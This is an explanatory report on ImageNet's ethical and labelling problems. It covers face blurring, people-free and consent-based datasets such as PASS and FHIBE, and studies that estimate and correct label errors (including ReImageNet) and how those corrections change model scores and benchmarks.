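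Prabhu and Birhane proposed several remedies besides deleting the worst pictures. Dataset makers could blur faces, train models on artificial images, or ask crowd workers to flag unethical pictures when they check the labels. They could also replace pictures with new ones of people who consent and are paid. Prabhu and Birhane had doubts about this last idea, since only wealthy institutions might be able to afford it and most volunteers might be poor. They also wanted ethics boards to review large datasets before anyone collects them, as in medical research.

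### The withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images

The audit had its quickest effect on another dataset, 80 Million Tiny Images, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) took down. Researchers at MIT and New York University had made it by searching the web for nouns from WordNet. According to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*, it contained nearly 2,000 pictures labelled with the N-word, as well as labels such as "child molester".

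MIT took the collection offline in summer 2020 after the news site The Register alerted the university, The Next Web (2020) reported. The makers apologised and blamed their automatic use of WordNet's nouns. They decided against cleaning the dataset because it was too large to check by hand and its pictures, at 32 by 32 pixels, can be too small for people to see what they show. In a statement quoted in Biometric Update's *MIT AI training dataset pulled down for racist, sexist, vulgar labels*, they said the dataset would not return and asked researchers to delete their copies.

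The withdrawal did not cover datasets made from the collection. One of them, CIFAR-10, is a popular test of object recognition that the ImageNet team used in its study of privacy.

### Blurring the faces in ImageNet-1K

ImageNet's makers kept the pictures in ImageNet-1K and tried hiding the faces. Yang, Yau and colleagues, most of whom had also worked on the review of the person categories, described this work in *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (2022). To find every face, they ran Amazon Rekognition, a commercial face detector, on all the pictures and then paid crowd workers to correct its results.

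Two graduate students checked 50 pictures from each of 20 difficult categories to see how much the workers helped. The software often mistook animals for people. It marked 32 non-human faces in the gorilla pictures, and the workers reduced this to seven. In the categories with many people, the software missed 43 faces, and 19 were still unmarked after the workers' corrections. The workers' corrections also made the protection fairer, since the software alone would probably have missed more faces in some groups than in others.

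The final count was 562,626 faces in 243,198 of the 1,431,093 pictures (17%). Prabhu and Birhane's software had found people in only about 6%. In 106 categories, more than half the pictures contain a face. Faces appear in 59% of clothing pictures and 48% of musical instrument pictures, but in under 2% of bird pictures.

The researchers blurred each face and blended it into the rest of the picture with this formula, which they applied to every pixel:

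new picture = M × blurred picture + (1 − M) × original picture

M is a mask that starts as 1 inside the box around a face and 0 outside it. The researchers blurred the mask too, so that M falls gradually from 1 to 0 at the edge of the box and leaves no visible border around the face. Where M is 0.25, for example, the new pixel is one quarter blurred and three quarters original. They also made a version that covers each face with a plain gray box.

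They then trained 15 neural networks three times on each version and tested them on pictures with the same treatment.

| Average accuracy | Original | Blurred faces | Gray boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 (first guess correct) | 70.0% | 69.4% | 69.1% |
| Top-5 (one of five guesses correct) | 89.1% | 88.6% | 88.4% |

Blurring faces lowered top-1 accuracy by 0.7 points and top-5 accuracy by 0.4 points, calculated before rounding. Gray boxes lowered accuracy slightly more because they remove everything they cover.

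The losses were much larger for objects that people hold or wear close to their faces. Top-5 accuracy fell by 8.9 points for "harmonica", 8.7 for "mask" and 6.0 for "snorkel". In these categories, faces cover a quarter to a third of the area around the object, so blurring the face often blurs part of the object too. Someone building a system to recognise masks would have good reason to avoid the blurred version.

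Blurring faces lowered top-1 accuracy for "Eskimo dog" from 50.8% to 38.0% and raised it for "Siberian husky" from 46.3% to 63.2%, although most pictures of these dogs contain no human face. The two breeds look so alike that choosing between them is close to arbitrary. Networks trained on the original pictures tended to predict "Eskimo dog", while those trained on blurred pictures tended to predict "Siberian husky". With five guesses, accuracy for both breeds changed by less than half a point, so the networks still recognised the dogs. It is unclear why blurring shifted predictions towards "Siberian husky". Blurring also lowered accuracy for one of the labels "missile" and "projectile" and raised it for the other.

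Blurring also did little harm to pretraining. Yang and colleagues tried four tasks with ordinary, unblurred pictures:

| Task | Model | Pretrained on original pictures | Pretrained on blurred pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects (CIFAR-10) | ResNet34 | 96.9 | 97.0 |
| Recognising scenes (SUN) | ResNet34 | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Locating objects (PASCAL VOC) | Faster R-CNN | 79.4 | 79.3 |
| Describing faces (CelebA) | Average of eight networks | 53.1 | 53.6 |

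The CelebA result, for attributes such as smiling or wearing glasses, is the least certain. The averages were similar, but blurring made one network almost five points worse and another eight points better. The researchers suggest that pretraining mostly teaches a network simple visual features, and that the network learns about faces during later training.

### Why blurring does not make people anonymous

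A friend may recognise someone with a blurred face from their clothes, build or surroundings, and software can use the same clues. A reverse image search may also find the original photograph, since most of the picture is unchanged. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that blurring does not guarantee privacy and worry that people will think it does. Prabhu and Birhane had suggested a form of blurring with a mathematical limit on how much it reveals. The ImageNet team chose simpler methods, partly because such guarantees can make a dataset less useful.

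Newer software may have weakened the protection further. Tech Policy Press' *AI can rebuild blurred faces so how do we protect people now* warns that image generators are good at turning a blurred face into a clear one. The generated face may not match the real person, though, and if the picture came from the web, it may be easier to search for the original. A gray box, unlike a blur, would at least remove all trace of the face.

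Blurring faces also leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. A photograph taken up a woman's skirt may not include her face, and a voyeuristic beach photograph is still voyeuristic with the face blurred. Removing such pictures requires a separate review, and graphic pictures were still in the Winter 2021 release of ImageNet-21K.

The study also led to a dispute over credit. When the team published a first version in March 2021, Prabhu and Birhane complained that it did not cite their paper, which had proposed blurring faces the year before. According to VentureBeat's *ImageNet creators find blurring faces for privacy has a minimal impact*, they said they had tried several times to contact the team, and that Prabhu had presented their criticisms in spring 2020 at a Stanford event that included Fei-Fei Li. Birhane called the omission part of "a pattern of erasure of Black women's work", in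 a statement quoted in AI Business' *Researchers blur faces in seminal ImageNet dataset*.

Olga Russakovsky, who co-wrote the study, told *Wired* that the next version would cite Prabhu and Birhane, and the published paper credits them with suggesting the method. They had a good case for a citation from the start, but it is less clear whether the team got the idea from them, since Google was already blurring faces in Street View by 2009.

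### Which version does ImageNet offer now?

In 2021 ImageNet's makers told VentureBeat that they planned to replace the original ImageNet-1K with the blurred version. In their ImageNet announcement that March, they said they had made a blurred version and were releasing the locations of the faces, but they did not mention withdrawing the original.

The original still appears to be the standard version. In June 2026, ImageNet's public download page sent visitors to Kaggle, a data-science website, for ImageNet-1K and did not mention blurring. It listed 1,281,167 training pictures, the same number as in the original. The blurred version has 1,281,066, according to *Dataset Card for Face-Obfuscated-Imagenet*, a page from another group that offers both versions. The unchanged total also suggests that the ImageNet team has not deleted the 61 pictures from Prabhu and Birhane's audit. Researchers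 who know about the blurred version can find its data through a link on the blurring study's project page.

### Training on pictures without people

Many developers use ImageNet only for pretraining and have no interest in recognising people. In *PASS*, Asano, Rupprecht and colleagues at the University of Oxford asked whether these developers need pictures of people at all. In 2021 they released a dataset of the same name, about as large as ImageNet-1K. They started from YFCC100M, a collection of Flickr material, and reduced it in stages.

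| Stage | Pictures left |
|---|---|
| Random pictures from Flickr | 100 million |
| Keep those with a licence that allows reuse with credit | 17 million |
| Remove damaged and single-colour files | 10 million |
| Remove those in which software detects a face or a person | 6 million |
| Take at most 80 per photographer, check by hand, remove duplicates | 1.44 million |

The final checkers, who were paid 150% of the minimum wage, looked for any remaining people or body parts, as well as number plates, signatures, names and offensive content. They flagged about 2% of the pictures. The licence is less of a problem here than in the collections Prabhu and Birhane criticised, because the photographers had agreed to reuse and no people remained in the pictures whose consent was needed.

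PASS has no labels, so it avoids ImageNet's problems with WordNet and search engines. It can be used for self-supervised learning, in which a model is trained on tasks made from the pictures alone. In one common task, the model is given two altered versions of the same photograph and learns to match them among many others. Asano and colleagues pretrained a network this way on ImageNet-1K, on ImageNet-1K with people removed by software, and on PASS. The table gives scores out of 100 on other tasks.

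| Task | ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-1K without people | PASS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising scenes (Places205) | 50.1 | 50.6 | 52.8 |
| Identifying pressed plants (Herbarium 2019) | 42.3 | 42.5 | 46.5 |
| Identifying flowers | 90.2 | 90.3 | 89.2 |
| Recognising objects (CIFAR-10) | 91.6 | 90.7 | 81.0 |
| Recognising ImageNet-1K's own categories | 67.5 | 65.6 | 59.5 |
| Locating people in a picture | 55.5 | 55.4 | 55.5 |
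| Mapping the surface of people's bodies | 65.0 | 64.8 | 64.9 |

Removing people from ImageNet-1K made little difference to most tasks, even those about people (middle column). For the last two tasks, the researchers trained the whole network further on pictures that included people, so it could learn about bodies at that stage.

PASS did much worse than ImageNet on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-1K's own categories. Leaving out people explains little of the gap, since a version of PASS that kept them scored almost the same on ImageNet-1K (59.7). ImageNet does better on both tests because it contains the categories being tested. When Asano and colleagues chose pictures without people whose mix of subjects resembled ImageNet's, the score on ImageNet-1K rose to 62.4.

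PASS can therefore replace ImageNet for much pretraining, but it cannot serve as a benchmark because it has no labels. It also has Flickr's geographic skew, with most of the pictures that have a recorded location coming from the United States, Europe and Japan. A system meant to recognise people, such as a car's pedestrian detector, still needs pictures of people at some point.

### Asking people first

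For those systems, researchers can recruit people who agree to appear. Meta did so for two video collections called Casual Conversations, and Sony AI did so for the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE). *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes how Sony made FHIBE and compares it with earlier datasets.

| | Casual Conversations, version 1 | Casual Conversations, version 2 | FHIBE |
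|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 45,186 videos | 26,467 videos | 10,318 photographs |
| People | 3,011 | 5,567 | 1,981 |
| Places | five US cities | seven countries | 81 countries and areas |
| What people reported about themselves | age, gender | age, gender, language, disability, location | age, pronouns, ancestry and most other details |
| Visual variety (higher is more varied) | 28.7 | 41.9 | 69.6 |

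Self-reports avoid the guesswork in ImageNet's demographic counts, but annotators still judged skin tone in both versions of Casual Conversations. Most of the videos show the head and shoulders of a person indoors, facing the camera, so researchers cannot use them to test whether software recognises someone lying down or half hidden. According to Xiang and colleagues, the published description of version 2 also gives no details of how Meta obtained consent. They criticise Dollar Street, which did document consent, for not stating AI development as a purpose.

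Sony's consent form explained how others would use participants' pictures and personal data. Only adults could take part, and they had to pass a short English test to show they could understand the form. Sony told the companies that recruited participants not to reward people for bringing in friends, since this could pressure the friends to agree. Participants can withdraw at any time and keep their payment. Sony then removes their pictures and tries to replace them with similar ones. It cannot delete every copy that other researchers have made, but participants still have more control than ImageNet's subjects had.

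The companies had to pay at least the local minimum wage for the estimated time, and the median payment to people in the pictures was 12 times that. Sony also used an image generator to paint over bystanders, who had not given consent, and details such as number plates. A person checked every picture. The edits changed about 10% of the pictures and made no significant difference in the tests where Sony compared results before and after.

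Even with a good consent form, Sony had difficulty getting real consent. Of the 28,703 pictures it received, it rejected 5,855, about a fifth, because of problems with the consent or copyright forms. It removed another 3,848 because it suspected that the sender was not the person shown. A close check of 400 people then found 14 whose pictures were already online. Those people may have submitted their own photographs, but Sony removed them to be safe. At the same rate, a few dozen doubtful cases would remain among the people it checked less closely. Xiang and colleagues suspect that fair pay contributed to the problem by making it worthwhile to send in pictures of strangers.

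### What FHIBE revealed about models

FHIBE's detailed descriptions let Xiang and colleagues look for the causes of unequal results. Three face-verification models, which decide whether two pictures show the same person, were less accurate for people who use "she". The researchers traced this to hairstyles, which varied more between pictures of the same woman. A developer could therefore train a model to handle changes in hairstyle instead of collecting more pictures of women. Models that divide a face into parts such as eyes and mouth did worse on older people, largely because they had trouble with gray and white beards.

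FHIBE also helped explain why software that locates people did better on darker skin in FHIBE but on lighter skin in FACET, an earlier test set. For one model, accuracy varied with how much of the body was visible. Among pictures that showed most of the body, accuracy did not differ significantly by skin tone. These are correlations, but without FHIBE's detailed descriptions of its pictures, a developer might have blamed skin tone alone.

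The team also tested two older models that connect pictures with language. CLIP chose a gender-neutral description for 69% of people who use "he" but only 38% of those who use "she". It was also more likely to place people of African or Asian ancestry in the countryside. The team asked BLIP-2, which answers questions about pictures, a deliberately unfair question about what crime the person had committed. Its answers were offensive more often for people with darker skin and for people of African or Asian ancestry. Xiang and colleagues gave the model no information about ancestry, so its answers were based on the photographs.

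### Too few pictures to train on

ImageNet-1K has nearly 140 times as many pictures as FHIBE. Sony intends FHIBE only for measuring and reducing bias, and its size suits that purpose better than training, because comparing groups takes fewer pictures than teaching a network from scratch what people and objects look like.

Even as a test, FHIBE is limited because it has few pictures of many narrowly defined groups. Combining age, pronouns, detailed ancestry and skin tone gives 1,234 groups, and half of them have nine pictures or fewer. For their main comparisons, Xiang and colleagues used only groups with at least ten people. About 45% of the pictures come from Africa and only 4% from Europe, which makes up for gaps in other datasets but limits what the test can show about Europeans. People also tend to stand in the middle of the frame, close to the camera, which probably helps explain why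 many models score higher on FHIBE than on pictures from the web. A developer who relied on FHIBE alone could overestimate how well a model will work in a crowded street.

Cost is the main obstacle to a larger version. Sony paid nearly $308,500 for the pictures it received, or about $30 for each one it kept. Checking, legal work and the data platform cost about $450,000 more, not counting the time of 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project at various points over two to three years. At $30 a picture, a collection the size of ImageNet-1K would cost about $43 million before those other expenses.

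## How many object labels are wrong, and what changes when they are corrected?

About 12% of the labels in ImageNet-1K's validation set are wrong, according to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026). Another 31% of the pictures have a correct label but also fit at least one other category. Researchers test their models on the validation set's 50,000 pictures because the labels of the official test set are secret. ImageNet's makers had found errors in only 0.3% of the test pictures they checked. Correcting the labels raises the scores of multimodal language models by five or six percentage points, but hardly changes those of the best conventional classifiers.

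### Kinds of fault

In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) set out to fix the wrong labels and found that many of the errors came from the categories themselves. The examples below come from their study and from Volkov and colleagues.

| Fault | Original label | What the picture shows |
|---|---|---|
| Plain error | pier | A suspension bridge and a cliff |
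| Several correct objects | computer mouse | A desk with a mouse, keyboard, monitor and printer |
| Near-synonymous or nested categories | laptop | A portable computer that fits "notebook" equally well |
| Name that does not match the pictures | canoe | A kayak |
| No valid object | one of four weasel-like animals | A vole, which has no category in ImageNet-1K |

The category "tiger cat" has several of these faults. WordNet defines it as a cat with a striped coat, which makes it hard to distinguish from another category, "tabby". Its pictures also include wild cats from Central and South America, which English speakers call tiger cats too, and tigers, which have their own category. OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, classed 24% of the category's training pictures as tigers and only 7% as tiger cats. The 24% is probably close to the true share of tigers, because OpenCLIP's classifications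 matched the label for 99% of the pictures in the tiger category.

Some category names don't match their pictures. WordNet defines "sunglass" as a lens that focuses sunlight to start a fire, but the pictures show sunglasses, which also have their own category. The "canoe" category contains mostly canoes in the training set, but all its validation pictures show kayaks. When Kisel and colleagues renamed the category "kayak", accuracy on it rose from 48% to 100% for OpenCLIP, a model that classifies pictures by comparing them with category names.

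Some categories overlap or usually appear together, although the organisers of the Challenge meant to choose categories that do not contain one another. For example, an African elephant is also a "tusker", and almost every picture of a sports car also shows a "car wheel". Kisel and colleagues listed 151 such categories. OpenCLIP's accuracy on the validation pictures was 73.5% for these and 86.6% for the rest.

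The same photograph can have two different labels. In ImageNet, 797 validation pictures also appear in the training set under a different category, apparently because ImageNet's makers removed duplicates only within each category. A model that has memorised the training label then gets the validation picture wrong. Leaving out exact duplicates raised the accuracy of one model trained on ImageNet from 85.6% to 86.6%.

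Wild animals are the hardest to check, since most people cannot tell similar species apart. An expert hired by Kisel and colleagues examined four categories from the weasel family. The label was right for 68% of the pictures labeled mink, 44% of those labeled weasel, 32% of those labeled polecat and 2% (one picture in 50) of those labeled black-footed ferret. Most of the pictures in that last category showed domestic ferrets. Luccioni and Rolnick (2022), in *Bugs in the Data*, had 20 experts check the dataset's wildlife and found many wrong labels, with a similar result for the black-footed ferret, according to Kisel and colleagues. Bird labels may be better. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, cite an estimate by experts from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology that at least 4% of them are wrong.

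### Corrections from 2020 to 2022

Many of these faults arose because ImageNet's creators asked workers about one concept at a time. Later researchers therefore showed people several candidate labels together. They used models to propose the candidates, since nobody can choose among 1,000 categories at once.

Tsipras and colleagues collected the top five predictions of ten models for each of 10,000 validation pictures and had crowd workers remove the implausible ones. Other workers then chose one label for each object and identified the main object. In 650 of the 2,156 pictures with several objects, most workers chose a different main object from the one in the original label. For example, a picture of a soldier in military uniform may have the label "pickelhaube", the name of his spiked helmet.

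Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, covered the whole validation set. They kept the original label for the half of the pictures where all their models agreed with it. Five people judged each of the other 24,889 pictures, answering yes, no or maybe to up to eight candidate labels side by side. A statistical method estimated how often each person made mistakes and weighted their answers accordingly. For animals, the original label counted as a sixth vote.

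This procedure produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 pictures and left 3,163 pictures with none. Judged by the new labels, the original labels were correct for 90.0% of those 46,837 pictures, and two models were correct for 90.5%.

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used a method called confident learning to choose which labels people should check. It uses a trained model's probabilities to estimate how often pictures of one category carry the label of another. It then flags pictures when the model gives their label a much lower probability than some alternative. Crowd workers checked 5,440 flagged validation pictures and confirmed 2,916 errors, or 5.8% of the whole validation set. Experts also checked a sample of unflagged pictures and found problems with 16% of them, which raised the estimate to nearly 20%.

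The 20% figure includes some correctly labelled pictures, because Northcutt and colleagues also counted a label as an error if a second label fitted too. Without those pictures, the experts' results imply an error rate of about 9%.

Vasudevan and colleagues examined the mistakes of a leading model with three billion parameters. An earlier expert panel had listed the correct labels for 20,000 validation pictures, and 676 of the model's answers counted as mistakes by that list. Five reviewers went through them all and discussed the doubtful cases. In one, the model had answered "taxi" for a yellow car with no taxi sign. The reviewers recognised a bridge in the background, looked up that city's taxis and found that the model was right.

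In total, they decided that 298 of the supposed mistakes were correct or unclear answers, or the result of faulty labels, which raised the model's accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%. About 40% of the remaining 378 mistakes would be obvious to a person who understood the categories, such as calling a piece of dough a jigsaw puzzle.

The teams that corrected the labels also disagreed with each other. In 2024, Kisel and colleagues compared earlier studies and found that 57% of the validation pictures had been checked by more than one team, but the teams gave identical labels for only 33% of the whole set. Each team had to decide for itself what an overlapping or badly named category meant.

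### ReImageNet

In August 2026 Volkov and colleagues, from the Prague group behind the 2024 study, published ReImageNet, a new set of labels for all 50,000 validation pictures. They recruited and trained seven annotators, aged 16 to 50, instead of hiring crowd workers. None were wildlife specialists, but the team included dog and car enthusiasts and people who knew geology. New annotators practised on deliberately difficult categories until their work was good enough. Later, the researchers sometimes gave several annotators the same pictures, without telling them, to check whether their labels agreed.

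The researchers divided the categories into 97 related groups so that an annotator would see easily confused categories together. Before labelling anything, the annotator looked through a category's pictures and wrote a definition based on them. WordNet defines "ear" as a spike of grain, for example, but nearly all the pictures show corn. The team preferred to rename such a category rather than throw out its pictures. The 12% error rate therefore doesn't count pictures as mislabelled just because their category was badly named, and it would be higher under WordNet's definitions.

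Annotators then drew a box around each object and gave it a label. A detection program suggested up to five boxes, and OpenCLIP suggested 20 categories, with example pictures for each. Annotators could accept, change or ignore these suggestions. For difficult species they consulted iNaturalist, a website with photographs that experts have identified.

The researchers expected to write the guidelines once but had to keep revising them. They first asked annotators to label every visible object. But some objects covered only a few dozen pixels and were recognisable only from their surroundings, so the labels depended on how hard each person looked. The researchers then changed the rule to labelling what a viewer notices immediately. Questions such as whether a toy gun is a gun led them to add marks for toys and drawings, for reflections, and for objects that a viewer can identify only by reading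 text.

Annotators are now going through the pictures again under the final guidelines, this time with suggestions from multimodal language models. The team expects only minor changes. The published counts are:

| Categories in the picture | Original label correct | Original label wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 28,685 | 2,763 | 31,448 |
| Several | 15,279 | 1,387 | 16,666 |
| None | 0 | 1,886 | 1,886 |
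| All pictures | 43,964 | 6,036 | 50,000 |

Of the 50,000 labels, 6,036 (12%) are wrong. Nearly a third of these are on pictures that no ImageNet label would fit.

Estimates of ImageNet's error rate still depend on which relabelling is used. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compared ReImageNet with the labels of Beyer and colleagues and found that, for 86% of the pictures, the two agree on whether the original label is right. The error rate is 15.7% by Beyer and colleagues' labels and 11.1% by ReImageNet, excluding the 2% of pictures about which ReImageNet's annotators were unsure.

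In ReImageNet, 33.3% of the pictures have more than one correct label, whereas earlier studies had found between 11% and 22%. Volkov and colleagues attribute the difference to their original rule of labelling every visible object. Their treatment of overlapping categories probably adds to it, because it gives some pictures of a single object several labels. A picture of an agaric automatically also gets the broader label "mushroom", and a woollen cardigan counts as both "cardigan" and "wool". The lowest earlier figure, 11%, comes from Northcutt and colleagues, who covered only flagged pictures and offered workers just two labels for each.

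To score a model, Volkov and colleagues compare its first answer with all the labels that are valid for the picture:

accuracy = pictures with a correct answer ÷ pictures with at least one valid label

An answer is correct if it is on the picture's list of labels or is equivalent to a label on the list. For example, if the list is "desk" and "notebook computer", "laptop" is also correct because the researchers treat it as equivalent to "notebook computer". The formula leaves out the 1,886 pictures with no valid label, so the denominator is 48,114.

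This is more lenient than the old rule, which accepted one label per picture. For a stricter test, the team cropped the pictures so that each contained only one labelled object. EVA-02, a conventional classifier with one of the highest scores on ImageNet-1K, fell from 91.4% on whole pictures to 77.8%, and Google's language model Gemma 4 fell from 75.4% to 65.8%. Volkov and colleagues suggest that conventional classifiers' scores fall more because they were trained on whole pictures.

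### What correction does to scores

The scores below are for the same 48,114 pictures, first with the original labels and then with ReImageNet's.

| Model | How it learned ImageNet's categories | Original labels | Corrected labels | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | Multimodal language model, general training | 70.95% | 77.04% | 6.09 |
| GPT-5.4 | Multimodal language model, general training | 72.54% | 77.64% | 5.10 |
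| SigLIP 2 (largest version) | Matching pictures with text | 86.74% | 88.99% | 2.25 |
| DINOv3 | Comparison with labelled ImageNet pictures | 86.49% | 87.69% | 1.20 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | Training on ImageNet's labels | 89.82% | 90.52% | 0.70 |
| EVA-02 | Training on ImageNet's labels | 91.33% | 91.38% | 0.05 |

Models that learned from ImageNet's labels gain the least when the labels are corrected. This may be partly because they started with high scores and had less room to improve. But SigLIP 2, which did not use ImageNet's labels, gained nearly twice as much as DINOv3 from almost the same starting score.

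The better explanation is that the training pictures have the same systematic labeling errors as the validation pictures. A model trained on them learns to reproduce ImageNet's wrong labels, and the original scoring counts those answers as correct. When researchers correct the labels, the model loses those points but gains points for correct answers that used to count as mistakes. For EVA-02, the gains and losses almost cancel out.

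*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, March 2026) reported results from an earlier stage of the relabelling, which covered 31,250 pictures from 625 categories and left out most wild animals. In 2,972 of these pictures, the original label was wrong but another ImageNet category was present. The published scores imply that EVA-02 gave the wrong original label for about 61% of those 2,972 pictures, and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, for about 38%.

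Models also learn which of several correct objects ImageNet tends to name. Beyer and colleagues calculated how often a model would match the original label if it picked at random among the correct labels. For "desktop computer" this was 30%, since most of the pictures also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Two of the best models of 2020 matched the label 71% of the time. Some of the progress on ImageNet therefore came from learning patterns in how it was labelled. Among the weaker half of the models Beyer and colleagues tested, a one-point gain in accuracy on the original labels came with a gain of 0.86 points on the corrected ones, but among the stronger half the gain was only 0.51 points.

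Correcting the labels narrows the gap between language models and conventional classifiers but does not close it. In the March study, GPT-4o was 13.7 points behind EVA-02 on the original labels and 7.7 points behind on the new ones. That study counted any answer as correct if the picture had no valid object, so its gains are not directly comparable with ReImageNet's. With ReImageNet's labels, GPT-5.4 was still almost 14 points behind EVA-02. It described the pictures without being given a list of categories, and a program then found the category with the most similar name. This probably lowered its score, since GPT-4o scored 5.5 points higher in the March study when it was given the list.

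Judged by the new labels, GPT-5.4 is right 46% of the time and EVA-02 36% on pictures that have one valid category and were originally mislabelled. GPT-5.4 also scores above its own average when recognising an object requires reading text, such as the name on a package, while some conventional classifiers score below theirs.

Rankings change less than scores. Of the 13 models in the March study, the top two and the bottom six kept their places. The five in between changed order, but none moved by more than two places. SigLIP 2 overtook EfficientNetV2, a classifier trained on ImageNet, for third place. ReImageNet's labels for the full validation set produce the same reordering. Correcting the labels therefore wouldn't affect the choice of the best model, but it could affect a choice between models a point or two apart.

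Beyer and colleagues also tried cleaning the training set. They divided it into ten parts, trained a strong model on nine of them and used it to check the tenth, repeating this for each part. They then removed the roughly 10% of pictures whose labels didn't match the model's predictions. Combining the cleaned data with a training method that allows several labels per picture and ten times as much training raised the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard network, from 76.0% to 78.5% on the original validation labels and from 82.5% to 84.1% on the corrected ones. Longer training alone had not helped, which suggests that wrong labels had limited the benefit of training longer. ReImageNet covers only the validation set, so it has no corrected labels for training.

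### Do labels made with a model's help favour such models?

All the large corrections used models to propose labels or to select pictures. The new labels could therefore favour models that resemble the helpers.

In one of the best-known results, Northcutt and colleagues ranked 34 models on 1,428 pictures for which most workers preferred a label suggested by software to the original. On the original labels, the large model NASNet came first and the small ResNet-18 came last. On the corrected labels, ResNet-18 came first and NASNet 29th. The researchers concluded that smaller models may be more useful when a dataset has many errors. But the suggested labels came from ResNet-50, a larger model of the same design as ResNet-18, and a picture was included only if most workers accepted the suggestion. This probably gave models of that design an advantage, and ResNet-50 itself rose to second place.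 Some of the reversal may still be real. On the whole validation set, correcting the errors left the ranking largely unchanged.

ReImageNet's annotators could choose any category, whether or not a model had suggested it, but Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that suggestions may bias people towards certain labels. This matters most in the current second round, because the suggestions now come from multimodal language models, which gain the most from the corrections.

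The timing of the March study counts against this as the main explanation. The five language models gained 6.0 to 10.8 points on labels that annotators had made before seeing any language model's suggestions, when the suggestions came from OpenCLIP. The SigLIP models, which work similarly to OpenCLIP, gained only 3.0 to 4.0 points, though they had less room to improve. Some of the language models use SigLIP to process pictures, so they are not entirely independent of OpenCLIP's kind of model.

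The researchers then had annotators look again at the 2,972 pictures with a wrong original label. For each one, they saw four answers in random order without knowing their sources: GPT-4o's, SigLIP 2's, the original label and the new one. When GPT-4o's answer differed from the new label, the annotators adopted or added that answer about half the time. GPT-4o's accuracy on these pictures rose from 34% to 55%. Kisel and colleagues take this as evidence that the model catches human mistakes. It could also mean that a plausible suggestion is hard to reject, which was already a problem with the crowd workers who built ImageNet. Still, in 31% of the disputed pictures with one label and 48% of those with several, the annotators kept at least some of their own labels and added nothing from GPT-4o.

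Labels from the weasel expert provide a more independent check. On 159 pictures, correcting the labels raised accuracy by 20.1 points for GPT-4o, 23.9 for the largest SigLIP 2 model and 6.9 for EVA-02. The pattern is the same as with the other annotators, so it does not seem to depend on those annotators being nudged. The comparison is not completely fair to EVA-02, because the researchers had renamed the black-footed ferret category "domestic ferret", which helps models that read category names but not one that learned the category from mislabelled training pictures.

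Nudging may well have contributed to the language models' gains, but it is unlikely to explain most of them. This could be tested directly by having some annotators label the same pictures without suggestions, then comparing the models' scores on both sets of labels.

### Errors in test sets derived from ImageNet

Researchers have built many test sets from ImageNet-1K. Some reuse its pictures and labels, while others use new pictures but keep its categories, including the overlapping and misleadingly named ones. Volkov and colleagues estimated the number of wrong labels in six sets with new pictures by looking at pictures for which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 gave the same answer. When two such different models agree with each other but not with the label, the label is often wrong.

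Sometimes both models are wrong, so the researchers subtracted the rate at which this happened on ImageNet-1K, using ReImageNet as the truth:

wrong labels = (disagreement with the test set's labels − models' shared error rate on ImageNet-1K) × pictures on which the models agree

For ImageNet-V2, a set of new pictures that researchers collected by ImageNet's own method, this gives (11.15% − 4.74%) × 6,801, or 436.

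| Test set | Content | Pictures | Estimated wrong labels | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | New pictures collected by ImageNet's method | 10,000 | 436 | 4.4% |
| ImageNet-A | Pictures that an earlier model got wrong | 7,500 | 433 | 5.8% |
| ImageNet-R | Drawings, toys and other representations | 30,000 | 456 | 1.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches | 50,889 | 2,861 | 5.6% |
| ObjectNet | Objects photographed in varied settings | 18,574 | 436 | 2.3% |
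| CounterAnimal | Animals in misleading surroundings | 13,334 | 293 | 2.2% |

Volkov and colleagues call these numbers lower bounds because the method cannot find errors in pictures on which the models disagree. But the method also assumes that the two models make the same mistake no more often on these sets than on ImageNet-1K. Sketches and pictures chosen to fool models are harder, so the models may share more mistakes on them, and some of the estimates could be too high.

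When models score nearly 100% on a benchmark, researchers often build a harder one from the pictures that models still get wrong. This selects mislabelled pictures as well as difficult ones, because a model's correct answer counts as wrong when the label is wrong. Guo tested 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet and found that all of them got the same 1,892 of the 50,000 validation pictures wrong. Of these, 61% had a wrong label (leaving out unsure cases), compared with 11.1% of all pictures.

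The increase follows from a simple formula:

share of wrong labels after selection = share before × (share of mislabelled pictures kept ÷ share of all pictures kept)

Mislabelled pictures made up 11.1% of the total. The selection kept about 21% of them but only 3.8% of all pictures, so about 61% of the selected pictures were mislabelled (11.1% × 21 ÷ 3.8). Only 11% of the pictures that all 66 classifiers got wrong were the kind a hard benchmark is meant to find, with a correct label, a single labelled object and no classifier naming anything in the picture.

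The published benchmark ImageNet-Hard clearly has this problem. It consists of pictures that a version of CLIP could not classify in any of 324 differently cropped views, and about half of them come from ImageNet. Using ReImageNet's labels, Guo found that 32% of the ImageNet pictures that could be checked have no correct label among the answers the benchmark accepts. For ImageNet-A, by contrast, one person labelled 200 pictures without seeing any model's answers and found errors in 10% of those that could be decided, about the same rate as in ImageNet. After models had selected the pictures, ImageNet-A's makers asked people to pick out clear ones of single objects, which may have removed many of the errors.

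Correcting the labels changed the models' ranking on ImageNet-Hard only slightly. When Guo accepted only the categories ReImageNet found in each picture, the best model's accuracy on the ImageNet half rose from 64.3% to 65.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. None of the top ten models moved more than two places. The best model gained points where the old label had been wrong, but lost points it had earned by naming things that were not in the picture.

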